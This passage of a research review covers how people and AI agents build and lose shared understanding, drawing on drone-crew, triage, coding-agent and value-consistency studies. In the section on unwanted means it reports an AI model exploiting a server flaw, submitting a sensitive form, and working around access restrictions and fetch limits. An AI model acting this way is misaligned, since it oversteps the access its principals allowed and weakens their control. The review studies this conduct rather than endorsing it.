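- New tactics allow crews to ignore aircraft that aren't heading towards friendly forces, but the agent still follows the old ones.
- The two have judged the level of threat differently.

The example is hypothetical and Wray and colleagues report no experiment, but as in Shattuck's results, most of the explanations concern facts and procedures. They propose that the agent keep a record of what it believes, what the operator probably believes, and which beliefs they share, so that it can find the source of the disagreement.

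### Drone crews with a synthetic pilot

Dayan's brigades needed to keep one another informed as the battle developed. Nancy Cooke and her colleagues have studied this kind of coordination for years in a simulated drone crew with three roles. The navigator plans the route and sets limits on speed and altitude, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer adjusts the camera and photographs ground targets. The three communicate only by text message.

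A good photograph requires three exchanges. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer negotiate a suitable speed and altitude, and the photographer reports whether the picture was good. If the navigator sends the information late, the drone may reach the target before the other two have agreed on a speed and altitude.

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, compared three types of crew, ten of each, with different kinds of pilot. The first type had as its pilot a "synthetic teammate", a program that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built to imitate human memory, language and decision-making. The second had a student pilot as inexperienced as the rest of the crew. The third had an expert pilot from the research team, who followed a script for passing on information and asking for it at the right time. Each crew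 flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, most with 11 or 12 targets.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crew's mission score** | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| **Pilot's own score** | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| **Efficiency at each target** | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| **Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5)** | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| **Updates on one's own status** | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
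| **Repeated requests** | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot did not differ significantly from all-student crews on the mission score, but they took longer to photograph each target. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) reached the same conclusion in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. Ten crews of each type are too few to show that the two were equally good. The synthetic pilot also stopped interacting with its crew in four missions, so the researchers had to estimate those scores statistically.

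The pilot's score can diverge from the crew's because they are based on different things. The pilot loses points for alarms, visiting targets in the wrong order and straying off course. The crew's score depends most on how quickly the crew takes good photographs.

In their messages, members of the mixed crews volunteered fewer updates and more often had to ask for the same thing twice, which may be why these crews were slow. Cooke and colleagues describe this as "pulling" information from teammates instead of "pushing" it to them before they ask. As all-student crews gained experience, their questions about each other's status fell from about 14 per mission to 7, which suggests they had learned to tell each other things in time. In the mixed crews, the number hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.8.

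But in those figures, the mixed crews asked fewer questions of this kind than the student crews even at the end, so they had less room to improve. Demir's later work describes mixed crews as pushing and pulling less than all-human crews. In the 2016 experiment, the synthetic pilot struggled with ordinary language, so people had a template for writing to it, which may have discouraged casual questions.

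The expert pilot's crews did best at almost everything, including dealing with surprises such as a new target mid-mission. Their odds of overcoming a surprise were about four times those of the student crews and seven times those of the mixed crews. Good timing probably helped, but the expert was also better at flying the drone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from coordination.

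Crews might also behave differently because they believe a teammate is a machine. Cooke and colleagues had tested this earlier with 20 all-human crews. They told half the navigators and photographers that their pilot was a computer. Those crews sent the pilot more suggestions in some missions, liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the end. They scored almost the same as the other crews, with 256 points against 259. The real mixed crews were therefore probably inefficient because of how the synthetic pilot behaved, not because they believed it was a machine.

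### Is team cognition knowledge or interaction?

Cooke and her colleagues developed the theory of interactive team cognition from this research. They argue that a team's thinking happens in its members' communication and coordination, and that these affect its results more directly than the members' knowledge does. A crew may have all the knowledge it needs, suitably divided among its members, and still miss its targets because they don't share information in time.

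The theory calls for different measurements. For each target, researchers record when the navigator gives the information (I), when the pilot and photographer negotiate (N), and when the photographer confirms a good picture (F). The coordination score is:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

If the information arrives at minute 1, the negotiation takes place at minute 3 and the confirmation comes at minute 5, the score is 4/2, or 2. If the information doesn't arrive until minute 4, after the negotiation, the score is 1/2. A score above 1 therefore means that the exchanges happened in the right order. The score measures relative timing, not speed, so a crew that took twice as long over every step would still score 2. Researchers track the score from target to target to see how stable a crew's coordination is and how it recovers from disruption.

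The experiment with 20 human crews gives the theory some support. After the first and last missions, crew members rated how closely pairs of task terms, such as altitude, airspeed and shutter speed, were related. Neither the similarity nor the accuracy of their answers changed significantly. But between those missions, observers' ratings of teamwork rose from 1.74 to 3.08 out of 5, and the average score rose from 174 to 268, though not steadily. The crews seem to have become better at working together without coming to think more alike about the task.

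The test may have missed some of what the crews learned. Crew members first took it after about 90 minutes of training and a full mission, when they may already have learned most of what the ratings could detect. The researchers also had to discard some of the pairs because one term appeared twice by mistake and another was missing. The crews' mental models of teamwork may have improved, such as their knowledge of when the photographer needs to hear from the pilot, but the terms concerned only equipment and flying. The researchers did measure knowledge of teamwork, but problems with the data kept them from reporting it.

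Researchers who measure shared mental models can make a broader reply. The reviews of human teams described earlier linked similar mental models to performance, even where ratings of teamwork explained little of the link. Communication also depends on knowledge, because a pilot who doesn't know that the photographer needs the altitude has no reason to offer it. The National Academies report cites a review by Endsley of 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. It also cites several studies in which shared situation awareness predicted team performance, including one by Cooke and two colleagues.

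Part of the dispute is about definitions. If interaction *is* team cognition, as the theory holds, no study could find that a team thinks well but interacts badly. In the drone task, a crew can hardly take a good photograph without the three exchanges, so a measure of those exchanges is bound to predict success, while a measure of knowledge may not.

*Validating Measures of Team Reorganization and Interdependency in Response to Uncertainty* (2024) applied further measures of interaction to a five-day experiment in air battle management, in which a team directs aircraft and other equipment from a distance. Teams performed better when their communications depended more on one another, and how they reorganised their equipment after an unexpected event also predicted performance. These measures describe what the teams did but do not show whether shared knowledge helped them do it.

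*Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws heavily on research with remotely piloted aircraft, concludes that mixed teams coordinate less well than human teams and struggle to reorganise when something new happens. It attributes this to the artificial teammates' failure to anticipate what others need, especially during surprises. The 2016 experiment supports this only weakly, since mixed crews overcame fewer surprises than student crews but the difference was not significant.

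To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure both knowledge and interaction in the same human-AI crews and see which better predicts performance on the next mission. Cooke and colleagues collected both measures from crews with the synthetic pilot, but their report leaves out the results on knowledge.

### Controllers who receive their own solutions

Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart, and they develop personal preferences. One controller might usually turn the faster aircraft, while another changes one aircraft's altitude. Designers of automated advice have therefore wondered whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own style.

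Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested whether air traffic controllers accept automated advice more often when it matches their own solutions. Experienced controllers first solved traffic conflicts in a simulator. Later they faced disguised versions of the same conflicts and received advice that seemed to come from an automated system. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than the colleague's, but they also rejected some of their own.

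These rejections suggest that people are inconsistent even when neither their priorities nor the traffic has changed, as the lens-model research would predict. Suppose a controller facing a certain conflict turns the aircraft left 70% of the time and right 30%. An adviser that replays one of her past decisions at random would match what she would do today 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An adviser that always suggests her most frequent choice would match 70% of the time. No adviser could do better without knowing what makes her choose differently on different days.

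Inconsistency may not be the only explanation. A controller may recognise that a solution is good and still reject it because she doubts the system or wants to stay in charge. To measure inconsistency, researchers could have controllers solve the disguised conflicts again without advice and count how often they repeat their earlier solutions. If they usually did, most of the rejections would be due to the apparent source of the advice.

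A single past decision is a poor guide to what someone wants, so it is safer for designers to estimate a person's preferences from many decisions.

### Would a medic delegate to a system that shares her priorities?

The In the Moment programme does this for decisions about casualties. DARPA (2022), the US military's research agency, planned it to run for three and a half years, starting with small military units that have to decide whom to treat first. One of its aims was to score how closely a person and an algorithm are aligned, so that the score would predict whether the person trusts the algorithm. The programme concentrates on decisions that have no right answer and on which experts disagree.

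McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe four priorities on which medics differ:

- **Merit:** how much a patient's responsibility for what happened should count.
- **Affiliation:** how far to favour patients from one's own unit.
- **Personal safety:** how much weight to give to one's own safety when there is danger.
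- **Search or stay:** whether to look for more casualties or keep treating the present ones.

*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by the software company Kitware, explains how a system the company built for the programme imitates a particular medic. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects each priority, and a simple formula picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's own scores. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on merit and 0.2 on affiliation. She has two patients with similar injuries, a bystander and a soldier from her unit who caused the accident. The model rates treating the bystander first at 0.9 for merit and 0.1 for affiliation, and treating the soldier first at 0.2 and 0.9. If the formula adds up the differences, the bystander is 0.2 away from the medic's scores and the soldier is 1.3 away, so the system chooses to treat the bystander first. For a medic who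 scored 0.3 on merit and 0.8 on affiliation, it would choose the soldier.

If the language model misidentified who had caused the accident, the system could choose a different patient than the medic would, even with exactly her priorities.

In an early test within the programme, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) had 263 civilians without medical training make triage decisions and then judge an AI system's decisions. When the system had made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explanations raised trust most when the two already agreed, so they seem to have strengthened trust more than they created it. The experiment didn't establish whether a participant and a system that made the same choice also had the same priorities.

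The most recent results come from military medical staff, most of them combat medics. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division and reported results for 64. They estimated each participant's priorities from a set of decisions. Participants then saw decisions by AI systems that were closely aligned with them, poorly aligned, or not aligned with anyone in particular (the "baseline"), and rated how much they trusted each one.

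Alignment predicted trust only weakly. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems differed on one priority and 0.23 when they differed on several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time.

These two results are compatible. Trust ratings depend on many things besides alignment, including how generously a person rates. When the same person compares two systems directly, her generosity affects both equally, and even a small preference can decide the choice. A person who rates one system 5 and the other 6 will pick the second every time.

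The 85% matches the programme's target for its second phase, which began in April 2025, but Kitware has described that target in two ways. One description is raising the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes it as the proportion of human decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a much greater achievement. Participants in a forced choice cannot keep the decision for themselves, so they have to pick a system even if they wouldn't trust either with a patient. In the experiment on everyday dilemmas described earlier, people could reject every adviser, and often did.

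The results also do not show whether people respond to shared priorities or to familiar decisions. McVay and colleagues calculate alignment by comparing participants' decisions with the systems' decisions. A participant who sees a system choose as she would may trust it without considering its priorities. Researchers could test this by giving the system information that the participant lacks, so that the same priorities lead it to choose a different patient. If she still preferred the system after learning that information, shared priorities would be the better explanation.

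Some evidence suggests that the scores measure something lasting. Participants' priorities, estimated from the written scenarios, predicted whom they evacuated and the order in which they treated casualties in a much freer virtual-reality simulation.

A British trial may add to this. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes tests in which Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, used the programme's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Participants reviewed the decisions of a lead "medic" and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system, so their feelings about AI could not influence the choice. Dstl had not yet published the findings when it announced the trial in March 2026.

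The In the Moment programme measures trust and delegation, which are different from performance. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, argue that evaluators must find out whether aligned systems are better as well as more trusted. That is difficult because the programme selects decisions with no right answer. An aligned system would also reproduce a medic's priorities even if her commanders or patients would reject them.

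### From the simulator to operations

Simulators let researchers repeat the same surprise with many teams, but they also remove some of the difficulty. Shattuck's officers had a week to study their orders in barracks and were neither tired nor under fire, so real subordinates might match their commander's intent even less often, though they can sometimes call and ask. The results show that a written statement of intent often isn't enough, but the 34% match rate may not hold anywhere else.

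The drone experiments have different limitations. Most crew members were new to the job and worked together for a single day, and the synthetic pilot predates modern language models. Today's systems can read ordinary messages without a template, so the synthetic pilot's trouble with language is weak evidence of how they would perform. Team members would still need to offer information before a teammate asks, whether the pilot is human or artificial, because the task requires it.

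Details of a simulation can also hide the behaviour that researchers want to observe. In the earlier drone experiment, the researchers interrupted communication to see how crews would react, but the crews mostly didn't notice, because people expect delays in text messages. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in a gunnery simulation with a robotic vehicle. The 28 cadets worked in pairs. Software played two of the other crew members, and a retired master gunner working with the researchers played the commander. Most of what the crew said was his instructions, so the researchers couldn't use the usual methods for analysing team communication.

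The medics in the latest In the Moment study are closer than civilians to the people who would use such a system, so their results are more relevant. But they were choosing between two systems on a screen, and their choices had no consequences. A medic who hands over a real decision remains responsible for the patient, and may want to keep control even if the system shares all her priorities.

The National Academies report notes that military teams often form at short notice from members with different training, terminology and security clearances, who join and leave at different times. A crew may need several missions together to learn when to speak up, and may never get them. Security rules may also prevent members from sharing the facts behind a decision with each other.

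An enemy can interfere with the information too, by shutting down sensors or secretly altering their data. Most experiments on shared understanding give teammates incomplete information but don't include an opponent trying to mislead them both. If a drone's pilot and navigator receive the same false position, they will agree on the situation, choose compatible actions and fly the drone to the wrong place.

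## Do language-model agents that know the goal act as people want?

Language-model agents often pursue the goals people give them, but they may follow an outdated plan or use means nobody wanted. In most of the experiments described so far, the person and the AI system worked through a task together. But agents now work alone for hours from written goals, plans and background files, so what a team agreed on may no longer make sense when an agent acts on it.

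Suppose the search team writes "Search the valley first" in a shared file at dawn, and the AI system flies the drone from that file. At noon, the ground party finds a glove on the ridge path. The person changes her mind and tells the ground party by radio, but nobody edits the file. The AI system still shares her priorities, but it keeps the drone over the valley all afternoon.

Software developers already do something similar by giving coding agents "context files", such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which explain how a project is organised, how to test it and which conventions to follow. Someone has to keep these files up to date, but *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes them as a long-term memory that saves developers from repeating the same rules in every session.

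### When the record outlasts the agreement

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research claim that shared information does not guarantee a shared basis for action. They base this claim partly on three cases from 2026.

The first was a small scientific team that used agents to help analyse biological data. The team kept its notes, definitions and past work in a shared repository. Before writing code, an agent would ask the team structured questions, one at a time. Three members gave three different answers to one question. The team settled such differences by talking but did not record much of that discussion in the repository, so someone who took over the work could see what an agent had produced, but not always why.

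The second was a machine-learning research team that met regularly to plan and review its work. Between meetings, members thought they were pursuing the same objective, but their ideas about priorities, success and next steps differed slightly. They reported that agents increased these differences by producing more than any one person could follow.

The third was the researchers' own workspace, which held written goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts. Agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but people often formed new intentions in meetings or while drafting. The agents could therefore follow an old goal even when a transcript in the same workspace recorded a newer one.

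Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle with four stages:

- **Build:** The team works out enough agreement to begin, for example that the drone will search the valley.
- **Act:** Members act on that agreement, which may itself change the situation.
- **Drift:** Their interpretations diverge, as when the person hears about the glove and the AI system doesn't.
- **Rebuild:** They renew enough agreement to take the next step.

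Drift can be harmless or even useful, so the team doesn't have to rebuild every time. Lindley and colleagues suggest rebuilding at "consequential moments", when an action depends on something that may no longer hold and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. For example, suppose a five-minute check always reveals an outdated plan. If searching the wrong area would waste two hours, the check is worthwhile if the chance that the plan is outdated exceeds 5/120, or about 4%. If a mistake would waste only ten minutes, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

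The cases make the problem believable but do not show how common it is. Lindley and colleagues call them "illustrative and generative rather than confirmatory" and say the framework has not yet been tested prospectively. They did not count how often an outdated goal led to a mistake. One of the three teams was also their own. Researchers could test the problem directly by planting outdated goals in a repository, putting the newer information in a meeting transcript, and comparing how often agents follow the old goal with and without a checkpoint.

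### Do context files help coding agents?

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents on 300 real software tasks from 11 popular Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had supplied context files. An agent succeeded if the program passed all the relevant tests after the agent's changes. The table compares the results with those of the same agents without a context file.

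| Context file | Average change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by a language model, popular projects** | −0.5% | +20% |
| **Written by a language model, lesser-known projects** | −2% | +23% |
| **Written by developers, lesser-known projects** | +2.4% | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the ones language models wrote (p = 0.038).

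The agents followed the files. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which helps explain the higher cost. But project overviews did not help them find the relevant code sooner, and one model searched for a context file that it already had.

Passing tests is only part of what people want, however. A developer may care which package tool an agent uses even if the program runs equally well with another, and the context files did get agents to use the preferred tool. The tasks in the second set came with detailed specifications, which left less for a context file to add. Gloaguen and colleagues did not compare up-to-date files with outdated ones, so their results provide little evidence about drift.

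Other evidence is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness from context files across three Python projects, but could have missed a gain smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the context did reduce wasted test runs. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites one evaluation in which such files helped agents succeed and another in which they reduced running time.

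An agent also can't follow a policy it hasn't read. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, by Yang, He and Zhou, studied agents in open-source projects that had rules about contributions from AI. Without a reminder, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, not counting AGENTS.md, which loads automatically. A team that assumed its agents knew the policy because it was in the repository would usually have been wrong.

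### Do models act on the values they state?

Three studies have used a standard list of human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz to compare the values that language models state with what they choose or advise.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, used the ValueActionLens test to compare seven models on 56 values, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 settings. Each setting combined a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. The researchers first prompted each model to state whether it agreed with a value in that setting. In a separate prompt, they had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

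In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a questionnaire about their general values and then had them choose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each dilemma offered four actions that reflected different values. The analysis also included 47 people who filled in the questionnaire and answered a sample of the dilemmas.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked models which of ten values their advice on a particular dilemma should encourage or discourage. The models then wrote the advice, and another language model judged which values it expressed.

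| Study | Statement | Action | How well they matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shen and colleagues** | Agrees or disagrees with a value in a setting | Choice between two actions | 81% to 86% of pairs, depending on the model |
| **Huang and colleagues** | General values questionnaire | Choices in dilemmas | Correlation of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people |
| **Rakshit and colleagues** | Values to encourage in a dilemma | Written advice | F1 of 0.40 to 0.50, compared with about 0.30 for random answers |

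Shen and colleagues also report F1 scores, which make the gap look much larger. The average for each model ranged from about 0.18 to 0.56. In their study, the score is:

F1 = 2D / (2D + M)

- **D** is the number of pairs in which the model rejects the value and also chooses the action against it.
- **M** is the number of mismatched pairs.

The formula leaves out pairs in which the model endorses a value and acts on it, which are by far the most common. Suppose a model endorses a value and acts on it in 77 of 100 pairs, rejects it in both statement and action in 8, and is inconsistent in 15. Its statements and actions match in 85% of pairs, but its F1 is only 16/31, or 0.52.

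The 85% match rate overstates how closely a model's actions follow its values, because some answers would match by chance. If a model endorsed 80% of values and chose 80% of the actions that expressed them, its answers would match 68% of the time even if they were unrelated (0.8² + 0.2²). A language model wrote the actions, and human reviewers judged only 88% of a sample to be correct, so some mismatches may be errors in the test.

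In the study by Huang and colleagues, people's choices matched their stated values only slightly better than the models' choices did, which suggests that the gap is not unique to AI. Someone can also show a low correlation without being insincere. For example, a person may value tradition but rarely choose the traditional option because it seldom solves a problem at work.

Rakshit and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking about values and advice for the same dilemma. However, they score advice that doesn't express a value as neutral towards it. A short reply that expresses two of a model's five stated values would therefore count as a mismatch on the other three. The judge's agreement with human raters was also imperfect, with a kappa of about 0.62 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

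Asking the models to reason first did not reliably help. It lowered F1 by about 0.04 for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and raised it by 0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash. Values such as power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its advice. When Rakshit and colleagues had other agents correct the mismatches, rewriting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning behind it.

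Writing advice is still different from carrying out a task. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,335 tasks in simulated workplaces and services. Each task set two values against each other without saying so, and a language model scored the agent's actions for how far they reflected each value. From these comparisons, Dong and colleagues estimated a strength θ for each value, so that the probability of an agent favouring value v over value u is:

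θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ)

For example, if loyalty has a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, the agent should favour loyalty in 75% of conflicts between them. Dong and colleagues then gave four of the models the same conflicts as multiple-choice questions. The models' priorities in their answers were often quite different from their priorities as agents. An agent's priorities also changed with the software that connected the model to its tools, and written instructions designed to steer those priorities changed them even more.

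These results have the same problem as the human experiments on feature and policy alignment. The researchers scored multiple-choice answers and sequences of actions differently, so part of the gap may come from the type of test. Either way, someone who relies on an agent should judge its priorities by watching it work with the tools it will actually use, since a chat about its values may not predict what it does.

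### Knowing the better action without taking it

An agent can also fail to use what it knows about its options. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) examined the internal activity of three language models as they moved around a grid or shopped on a simulated website. Researchers could tell from this activity which available actions would lead to better results, but the models did not reliably choose them. Changing the relevant activity improved the models' behaviour, which suggests that the models had the information but it had too little influence on their choices.

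A similar problem arises when an agent has to decide whether to answer a question itself or use a tool such as a search engine or a calculator. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) separates this into judging whether a tool is necessary and calling it. Most of the mismatches arose between the judgment and the call, so better judgment alone would not have prevented them.

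Predicting a teammate's actions is useful only if the prediction affects what the agent does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models can describe the turn-taking solution to a coordination game, or predict an opponent's next move, and still fail to adapt. In the mountain search, such an agent might pass a test of its mental model by correctly saying that the ground party will take the ridge, and then send the drone there too.

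In the lens-model experiments, researchers had to infer people's inconsistency from repeated judgments. With an open model, researchers can look for the information in the model's internal activity and test whether that information affects the choice. The model's users rarely have access to this activity.

### Do agents check what people mean?

Human teammates often catch misunderstandings by asking questions or repeating an instruction in their own words. Language models seem to do this less. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, in which models writing the next turn of a conversation did this less often than people and appeared to assume common ground. They also cite 2025 work by Dombi and colleagues as evidence that models can fail to ask clarifying questions. GPT-4.1 had a similar weakness in the puzzle benchmark described earlier.

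These studies show that fluent conversation is not enough to make an agent act as people want, since the models they tested could already converse fluently. They leave open how often the newest agents ask for clarification.

An agent may also check its work against its own misunderstanding of the task. In the experiment in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a coding agent's program passed the tests the agent had written, then failed the researcher's hidden tests of the same task. The agent's tests could confirm that the program did what the agent intended, but not that the researcher wanted this.

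When an agent doesn't check that it has understood a request, the person doesn't always check either. Lindley and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues (2026) in which people gave AI models infrequent, low-quality feedback. If the agent doesn't ask and the person doesn't comment, a misunderstanding can last until somebody uses the result.

Asking about everything would be slow, however. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication to Completion*, simulated teams of language-model agents that worked on software projects and gave each agent a score for how well it understood its task. In a complex project, the results were:

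| Communication | Final understanding (0 to 1) | Hours to finish |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.30 | 33.5 |
| **Unlimited** | 0.65 | 28.0 |
| **Only when it seemed worth the time** | 0.55 | 24.75 |

The most selective communicators finished first even though they understood the task less well than the teams that talked freely. Lu and colleagues built a link between understanding and speed into the simulation by calculating an agent's progress as its hours of work multiplied by its understanding. At an understanding score of 0.3, ten hours of work produces three hours of progress. If one hour of questions raises the score to 0.5, the remaining nine hours produce 4.5. The simulation therefore shows how a team might balance talking and working if understanding helps in this way, but it is not evidence that understanding makes real teams faster.

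### Reaching a goal by unwanted means

A goal can be current and clear and still leave room for actions that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, the company's language model:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
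- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

In the last two cases, the model could have stopped at the restriction and asked what to do. A person given the same task would probably take a fee or a blocked page as a sign that someone didn't want her to go further, even if her instructions never mentioned it. Written goals usually describe the result and leave out most of the methods to avoid. The museum's trappers had a similar gap in their instructions, and they delivered animals with broken skulls.

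The list does not show whether the disagreement was about the situation or about priorities. Claude may not have recognised what a restriction meant, or it may have recognised this and given it too little weight. Better information about the restriction would help in the first case but might not in the second.

Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies, and Anthropic says it notified each agency. It describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Anthropic chose which examples to publish, so they don't show how often Claude acts this way. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That prevents such actions on real websites during those tests,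 whatever their cause, but it doesn't make the model more likely to respect a restriction elsewhere.

### Renewing agreement as work unfolds

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that a team cannot agree once with an AI agent and then rely on that agreement. They give three reasons:

- **The agent's path can change.** It may choose new steps, use other tools or hand work to other agents after the person has approved the task.
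- **Its output can be hard to judge.** A fluent report may rest on weak evidence.
- **The agent itself can change.** A new version of the model, different instructions or a larger memory may alter how it behaves from one session to the next.

The last reason is a particular problem for mental models, because human teammates seldom change as suddenly as software does. Someone who has spent weeks learning when a drone's software fails to spot people may have to start again after an update, and may not know the update happened.

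Lou and colleagues make a conceptual argument and report no experiment of their own. Their argument applies best to long or open-ended work. If an agent has ten minutes to rename some files and nothing else is changing, one clear instruction is probably enough.

For longer work, researchers have proposed designs that let both the person and the agent adjust. According to Lindley and colleagues, Johnson and colleagues set out an influential one, coactive design, in 2014. It starts from how the person's work and the agent's work depend on each other, and requires that each be able to see what matters about the other's activity (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability) and influence it (directability). In the search, the person would see the drone's planned route, know that the drone turns back at a certain battery level, and be able to send it elsewhere.

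Most of the evidence that showing a system's plans and reasons helps people comes from systems simpler than language-model agents. In the Mars-landing experiment, people who saw the conditions behind an AI system's advice accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations. Walsh's disaster planners scored higher when they knew that the system could make mistakes and had different information. Participants in both experiments had a small amount of relevant information about a short task. An agent that works for hours can produce a record too long for anyone to read, so showing everything may help much less.

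Different kinds of evidence give checkpoints some support. The scientific team's question sessions exposed disagreements before an agent wrote code, though there was no comparison team that worked without them. Automatic checks have been easier to measure. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that a system called ContextCov turned the rules in context files into checks that run outside the model, and raised compliance from 67% to 88.3%. This works for rules that a program can test, such as which package tool to use, but a program can't as easily test whether the valley is still the right place to search.

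A checkpoint that depends on a person also takes up her attention. Lindley and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that designs that make people think before accepting an AI system's advice reduced overreliance but made the interaction more demanding. Lindley and colleagues therefore recommend saving human attention for moments such as handovers and actions that are hard to reverse.

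There is the least direct evidence about people's ability to redirect an agent. In the 40-site search described earlier, people could ignore an adviser whose priorities differed from theirs. Redirecting an agent several hours into a task is harder, because the person must notice the problem and then work out which of the agent's earlier steps to undo.

Frequent checks can also miss gradual change. Lou and colleagues warn that repeated updates may increase a disagreement instead of correcting it. Suppose the AI system asks every hour to enlarge the search area by 10%, and the person approves because each request looks small. After five hours, the area is 61% larger than she first agreed to, and the drone may be covering it too thinly to find anyone. Comparing each request with the original plan would reveal the change, but that plan may be out of date by then, so she would have to decide again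 how large the search area should be.
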